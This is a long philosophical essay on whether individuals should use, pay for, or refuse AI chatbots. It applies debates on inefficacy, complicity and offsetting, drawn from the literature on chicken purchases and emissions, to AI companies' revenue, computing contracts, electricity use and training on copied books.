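Offsetting works worst when the wrong is done to a particular author. In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, Broome distinguishes duties of justice, which we owe to particular people, from duties to promote good in general, and he thinks the private morality of climate change is entirely a matter of justice. In an earlier book he concluded that you shouldn't give your offset money to a charity that would do more good with it, because that would still be unjust to the people your emissions harm. Critics reply that offsetting may not satisfy a duty to those people either, if it helps other people instead.

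Suppose a company trained its chatbot on a pirated copy of a novel, and a user gives $50 to a fund for struggling writers. The fund may do a lot of good, but the novelist still has the same complaint. If a gift to one writer could make up for a wrong to another, a large enough gift could presumably make up for almost any wrong. Payment or an apology from the company would answer the complaint. Users can't supply either, but they can support the novelist's lawsuit or campaign for a law that requires companies to get permission.

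Refusing to use AI doesn't repair wrongs already done. When a subscriber cancels, a novelist whose work was used to train the model still gets nothing. Tank argues in *Offsetting and Past Emissions* that justice requires us to offset our past emissions, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time and keeps doing harm after we stop emitting it. People who used chatbots for three years before giving them up may likewise need to make amends for their past use.

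### Four options that don't satisfy

In August 2026, the programmer and teacher Greg Wilson described how hard it is to find anything worth doing. In *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI*, he argues that AI is both useful and unethical, and complains that hardly anyone will admit both. He has no patience with people who say that one person's choice makes no difference. Citing the philosopher Travis Rieder, he says that nobody has to do everything all the time, but that this doesn't excuse doing nothing. He also doesn't think AI is too big to control, because societies got lead out of petrol and asbestos out of walls despite fierce opposition.

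He then considers his options. He could refuse AI and tell others to do the same, but he doesn't expect people to stop using it, and thinks he would be "righteous but ineffective". He could wait for the financial bubble to burst, as he has been doing for 18 months, but he still wouldn't know what to do in the meantime or afterwards. Looking for ethical versions of the technology appeals to him as a teacher, but he doesn't know what to tell a young programmer about building software or starting a career. He would most like to see courts and legislators hold AI companies liable for the harm they do, but can't see what he could contribute.

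Kingston's advice would help with that last difficulty, because a donor only needs to know how to find people who can run a lawsuit. But Wilson had lost his job the previous October, and it is harder to donate without a salary.

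## Does one person's use or payment make a difference?

Greg Wilson is annoyed by people who say that one person's choice makes no difference, but philosophers have found their argument surprisingly hard to answer. OpenAI has over 100 million paying users. If one of them cancels, the company keeps the same computer chips and its data workers keep doing the same work. According to the inefficacy objection, buying a subscription has no effects, so its effects can't make it wrong.

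Philosophers have mostly debated this question using the example of buying chicken. Someone who thinks factory farming is terrible seems to have a good reason not to buy its products, yet farms raise so many chickens that buying one more or less hardly seems to matter. Much of the argument carries over to AI, although AI companies don't buy computing power in quite the same way that supermarkets buy poultry.

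### One chance in ten thousand

Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have given much the same reply to the objection. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes each of them at length before disagreeing. Norcross imagines 250 million Americans who each eat 25 chickens a year. The industry wouldn't cut production if one of them stopped, but it must do so if enough of them stop. Suppose it breeds 250,000 fewer chickens for every 10,000 people who give them up. If you give them up, you have a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a group of 10,000 and sparing 250,000 chickens. On average, that spares 25 chickens, the number you would have eaten.

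Norcross says the figure of 10,000 is a guess and that the exact number doesn't matter. If the industry responded only to groups of 100,000, you would have a tenth of the chance of making ten times the difference.

The same reasoning works for a chatbot. Suppose a company adds servers for every 10,000 subscribers and gives them up when 10,000 leave. Your cancellation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one that takes the company below a threshold, and if it does, it removes 10,000 subscribers' worth of servers:

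expected effect = 1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1 subscriber's worth

You have as much reason to cancel as if the company kept a separate machine for each customer and unplugged yours when you left, because the average effect is the same. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, though, cancelling has no effect.

### Shirts for the stove

Budolfson thinks this reply gets the probability wrong. In his counterexample, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts in his basement at the start of each month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and he sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, but you would have to be customer number 18,001, and anyone who knows Richard's sales knows there is almost no chance of that. The chance is far below the 1 in 5,000 needed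 for your purchase to add one shirt on average.

Budolfson believes real supply chains have similar buffers. Shops throw out meat or sell it for dog food, and ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and money allow, whatever the price. The buffers needn't be large, as long as we can rely on them. He compares this with voting when one candidate has a safe lead. A single vote could decide the election in principle, but you can tell from the polls that it won't.

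How much this matters depends on how well you know where the thresholds are. Take the chatbot company again, and suppose it changes its servers whenever the number of subscribers crosses a multiple of 10,000. Your best guess is that it has 1,005,000 subscribers, halfway between two thresholds. If your uncertainty follows a bell curve around that guess, one cancellation has these expected effects:

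| You are about 95% sure that your guess is right to within | Expected effect, in subscribers' worth of servers |
|---|---|
| 2,000 subscribers | 0.00003 |
| 5,000 subscribers | 0.43 |
| 10,000 subscribers | 0.99 |

Budolfson is right about people in the top row, and Norcross about those in the bottom row. The numbers are invented, but they show that the two sides disagree more about what an ordinary customer knows than about ethics.

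### What the chicken business does

McMullen and Halteman, an economist and a philosopher, answer in *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018) that customers know very little about a shop's ordering. You may know that your supermarket throws meat away, but that doesn't tell you how close it is to changing its next order. If the shop always wastes about the same amount, the waste doesn't change how it responds to sales. If a warehouse is restocked only when it runs low, that is just a large threshold of the kind Norcross had in mind.

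McMullen and Halteman also dispute Budolfson's picture of farmers. They argue that most farmers carry on when prices dip, but a few are always close to quitting, and those few respond. They estimate the size of a threshold from poultry industry figures. A typical large grower raises 329,000 chickens a year, or about 900 a day, and the smallest change a distributor can make may be to delay a delivery by one day. That would give each purchase a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds.

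Their best point is that thresholds are misleading. A vote that doesn't decide an election has no further use once the election is over. But if you don't buy a chicken, the grocer has one more in the fridge, which brings the next reduced order slightly closer. A cancelled subscription is similar because the company starts each later month with one fewer customer.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, give a more mathematical defence. They begin with large numbers, where the evidence is good. Economists have estimated that if people bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The figure is less than a million because extra demand raises the price, which puts some other buyers off. They then argue roughly as follows:

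1. A million extra purchases, scattered across the United States over a week, add about 760,000 chickens.
2. The expected effect of the million is the sum of the expected effects of each purchase, so the average is 0.76.
3. Your purchase isn't special. A million extra chickens is fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells over a thousand a week.
4. So the expected effect of your purchase is probably somewhere near 0.76 too.

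Someone could reject step 3 by insisting we know that sales are too far from any threshold for one purchase to matter. Isaacs and colleagues give a second argument that doesn't need step 3. Suppose you are 95% sure that Americans will eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens this year, which is a more precise estimate than most shoppers could make. However unevenly farms respond to changes in sales, you don't know where in that range sales will fall, so you have to average the effect of your purchase over the possibilities. On these assumptions, they calculate that one purchase adds at least 0.68 of a chicken on average.

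They also answer the objection that one shopper's signal gets lost on the way to the farm. Imagine that shops send their orders to wholesalers by carrier pigeon, and wholesalers send theirs to farms by skywriting, and that each method works one time in ten. Your purchase would have only a hundredth of its normal effect. But so would everybody else's, so a million purchases would add only about a hundredth as many chickens as they do now. Large changes in demand do reach farms, so it can't be true that nearly all individual changes get lost.

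This seems to me to be the decisive move against the objection in its general form.

The argument allows for exceptions, such as a shop assistant who knows exactly how many chickens the shop orders and when. It also depends on evidence that large changes in demand change production, so using it against AI companies requires similar evidence about computing power.

### Nefsky's doubts

Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, sides with Budolfson. She points out that Tyson, an American meat company, produced about 41 million chickens a week in 2013. If Tyson cut production only when monthly sales fell by 5%, the threshold would be around 8 million birds, and sales rarely differ that much from what a company expects. An executive at a large agricultural company told her that the fashion for gluten-free food had shrunk the market by about 5% without reducing the company's wheat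 production.

She also doubts that a company would cut production by as much as its sales fell, since it could advertise or look for new buyers and then cut by much less. Isaacs and colleagues can accept this, because an estimate like 0.76 means production falls by less than demand. The wheat anecdote is harder for them to explain, but it concerns one company, and a grower with less secure customers may have planted less.

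Chappell (2020), in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, replies that buffers protect a company only while its customers are predictable. If you are thinking of giving something up for moral reasons, an unknown number of other people may be too. For example, nobody could have used the previous month's figures to predict the surge in ChatGPT deletions the weekend after the Pentagon deal.

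Chappell also questions whether it is a fault in a moral theory to excuse you when you can't make a difference. Suppose it would take a million people to get past a company's buffers. If fewer than a million would ever act on moral grounds, they would fail even if they all acted, so the theory is hardly at fault for not asking them to. If more than a million would, you can't be so confident that the buffers will hold. This is clever, but a million people may be willing in principle while you have good evidence that most of them won't act, and then you can still be confident that the buffers will hold. By its organisers' own estimate, far more people joined QuitGPT than cancelled a subscription because of it.

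Nefsky also worries about harms that are tiny rather than unlikely. She imagines a thousand torturers who each add an almost imperceptible amount to one victim's pain and get a pleasant back massage for doing so. Judged by its expected effects, each torturer's act seems justified. Chappell answers that this depends on how long the pain lasts, since a slight pain that goes on for decades is a serious harm. If a thousand massages were worth more than everything the victim suffers, the problem would be trading one person's pain for other people's pleasure, which has nothing to do with inefficacy.

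Many people who accept that their own money makes a trivial difference argue instead that their choices influence others. Nefsky thinks this is true of fewer people than they suppose, because hardly anybody notices what you buy. She also objects that if Beyoncé buys fair trade coffee and thousands of fans copy her, but the fans' own purchases achieve nothing, then Beyoncé has tricked them into doing something pointless. The same objection could be raised against Bowman's reason for not paying AI companies, since Bowman expects the refusal to matter mostly by changing minds. Bowman could reply that people who change their minds may do more than cancel, such as voting for regulation or keeping generated text out of their classrooms.

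Nefsky concludes that most purchases effectively make no difference, but she thinks there can still be moral reasons against them. Elsewhere she argues that people can help to prevent a harm without making a difference to it.

### What $240 is to Anthropic

A subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, it would take in $68 billion a year, and one subscription would be about 3.5 billionths of its revenue.

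A tiny share of an enormous harm can still be worth caring about, so the smallness of one person's share doesn't prove the inefficacy objection right. Suppose that the harm a company does is proportional to its revenue, and that your subscription is worth $50 a year to you beyond what you pay for it. Cancelling then does more good than the $50 you lose if the company does more than about $14 billion of harm a year. If only a tenth of the harm varies with revenue, the figure is $140 billion. Someone who thinks AI could cause a global catastrophe may easily believe even the larger figure. Someone who worries mainly about data workers' wages may not, though they may also deny that a wrong to a badly paid worker can be measured in money.

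Some of the harm doesn't vary with revenue at all. If a company has already copied a novel, no cancellation will uncopy it.

Bowman argues that customers' money matters little because investors supply much more and most subscriptions appear to lose money. Anthropic's filings for its planned public share sale make this hard to defend, at least for Anthropic. In the third quarter, revenue covered about 97% of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses. (Its net loss was far bigger than that shortfall, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it on hand, so customers have been paying for most of what it does.

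Part of Bowman's claim still holds. Anthropic has $131 billion in the bank, enough to keep spending at its third-quarter rate for nearly two years even if it lost every customer. OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, depends more on its investors. A MediaPost columnist who switched from ChatGPT to Claude hoped to cause only "a soupçon of pain" to a company that had $13.1 billion in revenue the year before.

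The idea that subscriptions lose money comes partly from Sam Altman, who said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, at $200 a month, because people used it much more than expected (Fortune, 2025). That may still be true of the heaviest users. But *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. It spent another $9.7 billion, or about 60 cents per dollar, on computing for research and future models. At those average rates, your $240 would correspond to about $35 of spending on answering your questions and about $143 on research and future models. Flat subscriptions may well be less profitable than the average, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay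 by use.

Revenue also attracts investment. If the guesses in Michael Dickens's offset calculation are right, a $240 subscription adds $1,680 to an AI company's value and lets it raise an extra $84 to $336 from investors. This indirect effect could be as large as the fee itself, which is another reason to think that customers' money matters.

### Contracts signed years ahead

AI companies have one buffer much like Richard's pile of T-shirts. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing from its main partners, and that it owes much of this no matter how little its customers use. Nolan puts the company's total commitments, including other infrastructure, at $895.4 billion. Customers can often cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but if you cancel, Anthropic still has to pay for the computing you would have used.

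In the short run, then, the objection is stronger for AI than for chicken. But long contracts don't cover all the computing that AI companies buy. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts. A company probably buys the more expensive computing because the cheaper computing has run out. If so, it can respond to lower demand by buying less of the expensive computing, and customers can affect those purchases even while the long contracts stay as they are.

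Over several years, the contracts also depend on customers. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", because otherwise it can't pay for what it has ordered. A company that had ordered too much would order less next time. McMullen and Halteman make the same point about farmers, who they expect would take between six months and a year to respond to lower demand. The response would surely take longer for data centres.

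Some evidence also supports the claim about large numbers that Isaacs and colleagues' argument requires. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, and its spending on serving customers was 2.35 times as much. So more demand did bring more computing, though not nearly in proportion. Cheaper computing and more efficient models might account for much of the difference. The figures are too rough to produce an estimate for AI comparable to the 0.76 figure, but they don't suggest that the effect is zero.

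Whether refusing to use a service makes a difference also depends on what the company does with the capacity you free. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) is about actions that make no difference because somebody else would do the same thing instead. It uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which George is offered a job developing chemical weapons and another chemist will take it if he refuses. George's work would have a large effect, but his refusal changes nothing. Singer's kind of reply can't help here, because there is no tiny probability to multiply by a large number.

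Something like this could easily happen with computing. If Anthropic has more demand than its machines can handle, another customer may get the machine time you give up. If it has spare machines, it may cut its prices to fill them. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, though competition may be the main reason. Anthropic could also use the spare machines for research. It already spends four times as much on computing for research as on computing for serving customers. In that case, if you cancelled because you feared more powerful models, you could be helping Anthropic develop them.

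Venkatesh thinks this kind of substitution is common in markets and can remove an effect completely, as it does in George's case. But Venkatesh expects it only to shrink the effect of one person's cuts in carbon emissions, and computing seems closer to the emissions case. When a customer leaves, the machine they used can serve someone else only if someone else wants it. Research needs money as well as machines, and someone who stops paying takes that money away whatever happens to the machine.

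### Refusing pictures on a flat subscription

Many selective refusers keep paying. Suppose a programmer pays $20 a month for a chatbot that writes code and makes pictures, but stops making pictures on moral grounds. The company still receives $240 a year from the programmer, now a lighter user, and no longer has to pay for making the pictures, so it ends up slightly better off. Sacra's *Flat ChatGPT Pricing Caps Revenue*, a piece of investor research, describes it as a weakness of ChatGPT's business that heavy and light users often pay the same $20.

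Pay-per-use access is different because the bill depends on usage, as OpenAI's *How can I stop my API subscription?* confirms. If the programmer's monthly bill were $12 for code and $8 for pictures, giving up pictures would withhold $96 a year.

| What the programmer does | Withheld on a $20 flat subscription | Withheld when paying by use |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up pictures, keeps code | $0 | $96 a year |
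| Gives up code, keeps pictures | $0 | $144 a year |
| Gives up both and cancels | $240 a year | $240 a year |

A person who refuses to generate pictures because they don't want to fund the company still pays it the same amount if they keep a flat subscription. But someone who no longer needs a $200-a-month plan and moves to a $20 one withholds $2,160 a year, and an illustrator who cancels a separate picture generator withholds the whole fee.

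Whether one person's use or payment crosses a threshold matters less if the reason for refusing AI is downstream harm. When a magazine commissions a cover instead of generating one, an illustrator gets the job, even if the magazine also subscribes to a chatbot.

For people who use AI at work, their employer's payments may matter more than their own subscription. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by use, according to Kahn. A programmer who cancels a personal subscription but runs Claude all day at the office may bring Anthropic much more than the subscription's $240 a year. Using Claude less at work would then reduce Anthropic's revenue, unless the employer has agreed to pay a fixed minimum. Anthropic has been encouraging large customers to sign multi-year contracts with such minimums in return for lower prices.

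### Using it for free

Some critics of AI companies regard free use as harmless, or even as a small act of sabotage, because free users cost money to serve and pay nothing. Most ChatGPT users don't pay. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told New England Public Media (2026) that subscribers would always be a minority, and that the company had introduced subscriptions to keep the site usable when demand exceeded its computing capacity, rather than to make money.

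Free use helps the company in other ways. Sacra notes that OpenAI has tested advertising on its free service and its cheap Go plan, so some free users now bring in revenue. Some will start paying later. In June 2026, when OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers, Turley thought that number could quadruple. Free users also count towards the user totals the company shows investors. A free user who never sees an advertisement, never upgrades and never tells anyone about the service may cost OpenAI more than they bring in, but it would be hard for them to know.

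Trying to cost the company money means making its computers do more work, which uses more electricity. Anyone who objects to the data centres as well as the company would be adding to one harm to reduce the other.

### Electricity

Even on a flat subscription, then, using AI less can save power. Budolfson would doubt this as well, because he argues that switching off a light at home changes the neighbourhood's voltage too little for any power station to detect, so the expected effect on power production is essentially zero. But if a million households switched off their lights, power stations would certainly produce less, so the point about carrier pigeons applies here too. Anything that stops one household's saving from reaching the power stations ought to stop a million households' savings in the same proportion.

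Some uses of AI take far more electricity than others. Google estimated in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, which would run a 1,000-watt heater for less than a second. In tests published in 2024, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell found that generating an image used about 2.9 watt-hours on average. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that generating a five-second video with one freely available model used about 940 watt-hours. Simon Couch's estimate of his own heavy use of a coding assistant comes to roughly one kilowatt-hour a day, based on Google's figure per prompt.

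| Use | Watt-hours | Equivalent in text prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One text prompt | 0.24 | 1 |
| One image | 2.9 | 12 |
| One five-second video | 940 | 3,900 |
| One day of heavy coding with an assistant | 1,060 | 4,400 |

These figures come from different models and methods, and they go out of date quickly. Google included idle machines and cooling, while the image tests measured only the computer doing the work. A difference of two or three times might mean nothing, but a difference of several hundred times is probably real.

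The usual pattern of refusal doesn't match electricity use very well. Heiss refuses images, video and prose but accepts code. Refusing video is a sensible way to save electricity, but refusing prose saves almost none, and someone who made one picture every day for a year would use about as much in total as Couch's coding assistant uses in a day. Heiss mostly asks for short pieces of code and rewrites them, so he probably uses far less than Couch. But a programmer who leaves an assistant running all day and turns down the occasional picture for the sake of the climate would save more electricity by using the assistant less.

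## Can a user be complicit without making a difference?

Some people would keep refusing AI even if you proved that their refusal changed nothing, because they don't want to be complicit in what AI companies do. But helping someone do wrong usually means making the wrong easier, more likely or worse, so it isn't obvious how a customer could be complicit in something that would happen in the same way without them.

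The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin have worked out a definition of complicity, and Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, asks whether shoppers meet it. On this definition, you are complicit in somebody else's wrongdoing if:

1. you do something, neither by accident nor involuntarily, that contributes causally to the wrongdoing;
2. you believe, or ought to believe, that the other person is doing wrong or plans to;
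3. you believe, or ought to believe, that what you do will contribute to it.

If Andy draws a floor plan of a bank for Bill, knowing that Bill means to rob it, Andy meets all three conditions even if he never goes near the bank. Lepora and Goodin think that any act meeting the conditions is pro tanto wrong, however small the contribution, and that the person has a moral case to answer, though they allow that there may be a good answer.

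The first condition excuses someone who gets a generated answer from a search engine without asking for one. It's less clear whether it excuses a programmer whose employer insists on a coding assistant. Bowman thinks using a model is certainly not unethical if you have no choice, but most programmers have a choice, though an expensive one. It seems better to say that they use the assistant voluntarily and have a strong reason to.

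The other two conditions excuse people who couldn't have known. Katz imagines a shopper who buys from a website that advertises fair-trade dresses but secretly resells slave-made ones. The shopper becomes complicit only if she finds out and keeps buying. People who switched to Claude before they could have known about its military use were in a similar position.

### Bob's Dresses and Big Box

Katz compares two purchases. Aisha finds a cart selling embroidered dresses in a shopping mall. The owner, Bob, cheerfully explains that he has them made by slaves, many of them children, in a country where slavery is legal. Carla finds similar dresses at Big Box, a national chain, and learns from a boycott website that Big Box buys them from factories that use child slaves.

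Many people feel that Aisha and Carla would both be complicit if they bought a slave-made dress. Aisha's case is fairly easy to explain, because Bob might notice the lost sale if she didn't buy, and plan accordingly. Big Box expects its sales to vary and expects to mark down or throw away what it can't sell, so it will probably act the same whether or not Carla buys. If complicity requires making a difference, Carla isn't complicit. Aisha could then avoid complicity in slavery by buying her slave-made dresses only from Big Box. By the same logic, anyone worried about being complicit in what AI companies do should subscribe to the largest one, because it is the least likely to notice.

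Katz avoids this result by distinguishing between contributing to an outcome and making a difference to it. Suppose a measure needs three votes to pass, and four people vote for it. No single vote made a difference, because the other three were enough. The outcome is overdetermined, meaning that there was more than enough to bring it about. If only difference-makers were causes, none of the four voters would have caused the measure to pass.

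Legal theorists have a test for such cases. An act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of things that happened and were together enough for the result. The votes of A, B and C were enough together but wouldn't have been without A's, so A's vote was a cause. By the same reasoning, so were the others.

Now suppose Big Box would stop selling the dresses if fewer than 10,000 people a year bought them, but a million do. Carla's purchase and any 9,999 others are enough to keep the dresses on sale, and without hers that group would be one short. So she contributes, although she makes no difference. Katz also imagines 10,000 strangers who each throw a rock at a man called Chen. The rocks all hit him at once and kill him, though ten would have been enough. Each thrower can truthfully say that Chen would have died anyway, but it would be very odd to conclude that none of them did anything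 wrong.

A subscriber to ChatGPT is in Carla's position if losing enough subscribers would change what OpenAI does. If Bowman were right that even a worldwide boycott would leave the industry just as powerful, a subscription couldn't contribute to that power even as one of many. But it is hard to believe that such a boycott would leave Anthropic just as powerful, since its customers pay for most of what it does.

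Using a company's product doesn't always contribute to the company. Someone who takes a discarded dress from the bin behind Big Box and wears it gives the shop nothing, and Katz doesn't count that person as complicit. Running a free model on a laptop comes close to this, though the company may still count the download.

### How much a tiny contribution weighs

Lepora and Goodin judge an act of complicity by multiplying the badness of the main wrong by the size of the contribution. A $240 subscription is about 3.5 billionths of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its recent rate, and we can treat that share as the size of a subscriber's contribution. If an AI company mistreated 4,000 data workers on each of 250 working days a year (invented numbers), that would be a million days of mistreatment, and the subscriber's share would be less than two minutes of one worker's day.

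In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith suggests that an injustice might be too minor to make a purchase impermissible if it involves only, say, the 60 seconds that a sweatshop worker might spend sewing sleeves into T-shirts. One could take the stricter view that no injustice is too small to matter, or that small ones are acceptable only for the sake of something morally important, which shopping rarely is.

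The multiplication gives a very different result if the wrong is large enough. Someone who thinks an AI company adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing all eight billion people should count eight million expected deaths a year, and the subscriber's share is then about a thirty-fifth of a death. That would be far too much harm to justify a year's help with spreadsheets. But the result depends entirely on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is also invented.

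Katz thinks that for ordinary wrongs, even very serious ones, the reason against such a tiny contribution is weak. When you turn on a gas oven you create a very small risk of killing somebody, and it isn't clear that this is wrong. So a lot depends on what Carla would have to give up. Suppose she could order a dress made by well-treated workers:

- If it is just as nice and costs the same, she has no good reason to buy the slave-made one, and it would be wrong to.
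- If it costs three times as much, and she is on a low income and shopping for her daughter's first day at school, buying from Big Box may not be wrong.
- If it costs three times as much and she can reasonably afford it, Katz is inclined to say she should pay, but isn't sure.

People choosing between chatbots are often in the first situation if they object to something that only one company does, since a rival may cost the same and work just as well. But if they object to training on other people's work, switching between the large companies doesn't help. They would have to use a less capable model or none at all, and how much they would lose depends on what they wanted the chatbot for.

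Katz also looks for reasons that don't shrink with the size of the contribution. Someone who hates slavery and keeps buying from slavers fails to live by their own values, and may become more indifferent to wrongdoing in general. They may also disrespect the victims. In one example, Felix goes to a festival in honour of a politician whose laws are unjust to a friend's social group. When Felix tells the friend that it was just harmless fun, the friend replies that Felix could have shown more care by staying away.

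This last reason may matter more for AI than for dresses. Few shoppers will meet the person who sewed their clothes, but many chatbot users have a friend who writes or draws for a living. If your friend's novel was in the training data, they could reasonably be hurt that you pay for the chatbot, even if you only use it to tidy your expenses. Katz classes this sort of thing as an offence to the victims that falls short of a clear moral wrong.

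Katz concludes that Carla is complicit and has some reason not to be, but this doesn't show that buying from companies that do wrong is usually wrong all things considered. If she gave what she saved on the dress to an effective charity, buying it might be acceptable, though giving the money without buying the dress would be better still. Somebody who pays for Claude and donates to a data workers' group could defend themselves in the same way, but could likewise be told that it would be better still to donate without paying for Claude.

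### Joining in

Christopher Kutz argues that you can be responsible for what a group does even if your part made no difference. He thinks people act jointly when they have roughly the same goal in mind and each does something meant to contribute to it. On this view, the crews who bombed Dresden in the Second World War all share responsibility for the destruction, although the city would have been just as ruined with one crew fewer. That includes an airman who opposed the raid but flew to avoid a dishonourable discharge.

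Katz doubts that shoppers join in anything of this kind. Big Box's employees share the goal of selling things at a profit, but Carla only wants a dress. The philosopher Adrienne Martin has argued that Carla joins the other customers, whose combined purchases influence what the shop stocks. Katz replies that Carla probably isn't thinking about the other customers at all. Lawford-Smith makes a similar point about responsibility. If one consumer said that "we" should stop exploiting the poor, another could fairly ask who "we" are, because consumers have no way of deciding anything together.

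Like Carla, most people who pay for a chatbot want their code to run and don't care whether OpenAI dominates the market. Kutz's account fits boycotters much better. People who cancelled ChatGPT for QuitGPT's reasons had a shared goal and meant to contribute to it, so they could claim some of the credit if OpenAI ever gave in, however little difference each of them made.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, thinks this reasoning is backwards. If I believe that cancelling my subscription is useless, telling me that I would be doing my part doesn't help, because I can't see how something useless could be my part. And if expressing support is enough to count as taking part, I could take part by holding up a banner while keeping my subscription.

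The philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren propose that you take part in what a group does whenever you add to the relevant total, whatever you intend. Nefsky answers with an example in which a vending machine sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change, and two starving hikers have no money. One passer-by puts in $5 and another puts in $10, which together buy three bars. A third passer-by has only a quarter. Adding it would raise the total to $15.25, which still buys only three bars, and it's hard to see any moral reason to put it in.

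Every prompt adds to a company's usage figures in much the same way. In its original form, Wieland and van Oeveren's view also didn't allow for degrees of participation, so it can't be a good guide to how much anyone should worry. It implied that a person who asked a chatbot one question all year took part just as much as someone who ran a coding assistant every day.

### Helping without making a difference

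Nefsky argues instead that you can help to bring something about without making a difference to it. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, explains that two things must still be possible when you act: that the outcome will fail to happen partly because too few people act as you do, and that it will happen partly because enough people do.

Asker illustrates this with passengers using buckets to bail out a ship that is taking on water. Unknown to them, infallible pumps will start just in time if the passengers fail. If the passengers keep the ship afloat themselves, each of them is part of the cause, but none of them has helped, because the ship was never going to sink. Without the pumps, each bucket would have helped, even if the ship would have stayed afloat with one fewer.

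This is narrower than Katz's idea of contributing, which covers the buckets in both cases. It also better explains what someone might hope to achieve by refusing AI. Suppose you want AI companies to ask authors for permission before they train their next models. Nobody knows whether they will, and their decision might depend partly on how many customers object. So refusing to subscribe could help, at least if you tell somebody why.

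The strength of this reason depends on how serious the outcome is, how much you could contribute and how uncertain the outcome still is. Asker objects that the reason to help can therefore be as weak as the reason to act for a tiny expected effect. New laws or technology could solve many of the problems that worry consumers, with consumers playing only a small part. For example, a court ruling on fair use could settle whether AI companies need authors' permission, whatever subscribers do. Nefsky's account explains why refusing needn't be pointless, but other considerations can still easily outweigh a small chance of making a small contribution.

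### How essential the harm is to the product

Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, thinks that simple appeals to complicity would count against almost everything we buy. (Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong whatever their effects.) Oil companies routinely violate people's rights, and almost everything in a shop is transported using oil. If any connection with wrongdoers were a strong reason not to buy something, there would be a strong reason not to buy even a can of vegetables. He also quotes Lepora and Goodin's own complaint that in ordinary use the word complicity "amounts to little more than empty name-calling".

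He proposes asking how essential the harm is to the product, measured by how much the world would have to change for you to have the same product without the harm. The bigger the change, the stronger your reason not to buy it. Violent criminals reportedly control the supply of many of the avocados that North Americans eat, but avocados would grow perfectly well without them. Buying a variety that grew only when watered with the blood of healthy people would be much worse, even if the total harm were the same.

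On this view, several of the usual complaints about AI give users only weak reasons to refuse it. You would get the same chatbot if the company paid its data workers twice as much or the data centre ran on clean power. Companies that downloaded pirated books could have bought them instead. De Fine Licht's reply to Kutz, that exploitation isn't built into AI, relies on much the same idea.

Training on people's work without their permission is harder to classify. If developers could make an equally good chatbot using only work shared with permission, the wrong would be inessential to the product. If they couldn't, it would be much closer to essential. Budolfson adds that a harm counts as more essential when the makers planned it as part of production. A company that planned from the start to use authors' work without asking is therefore worse to buy from than one that did so by mistake.

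The proposal awkwardly implies that the more easily a company could stop mistreating people, the less reason its customers have to avoid it, even though the company has less excuse. Budolfson would say that the blame then belongs to the company. He says that if a powerful villain bribed regulators and made the harm behind all our food 25% worse, our meals wouldn't become 25% more objectionable. That is fair about food, which everyone needs. But if a chatbot company could cheaply pay its data workers properly and doesn't, you still have a reason to prefer a rival that does.

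### Wrongs that are already over

Someone who subscribes to a chatbot in December 2026 can't have caused a company to copy a novel several years earlier. Likewise, Aisha can't have caused the dress on Bob's cart to be made, because it was finished before she saw it. But by buying it, she would contribute to Bob's plan to make money from slave-made dresses, which succeeds only if somebody buys them. If an AI company planned to copy books without paying and then sell the result, its subscribers make that plan profitable.

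Bob needs slaves to make more dresses, but a chatbot can answer more questions without any new copying. Paying for the chatbot therefore always rewards the old copying, but it encourages more copying only if the money helps train later models in the same way.

Nefsky distinguishes open cases, where what people do can still affect the outcome, from closed cases, where the outcome is settled. The company's copying of that novel is a closed case, so nobody can now help to prevent it. Whether the novelist gets paid and whether the next model is trained with permission are open, as are data workers' wages and the emissions from next year's electricity, so you can still help with any of these.

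You can also benefit from a wrong you had no part in. Lawford-Smith finds consumers complicit in labour injustice and asks whether that complicity gives them as much responsibility as benefiting from the injustice does. People often both contribute and benefit, but they can do one without the other. A person who runs a free model on a laptop benefits from the copied books without paying anyone, while someone who forgets to cancel a subscription and never logs in contributes without benefiting.

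Benefiting from a wrong seems to call for a different response from contributing to it. If a thief leaves a stolen bicycle in your garden, you haven't done anything wrong, but you ought to give it back. A chatbot user can't give a novel back, but they can support the author's claim to be paid. Anthropic's settlement of about $3,000 a book weakens that claim for the authors it covers, but people whose work isn't included get nothing from it.

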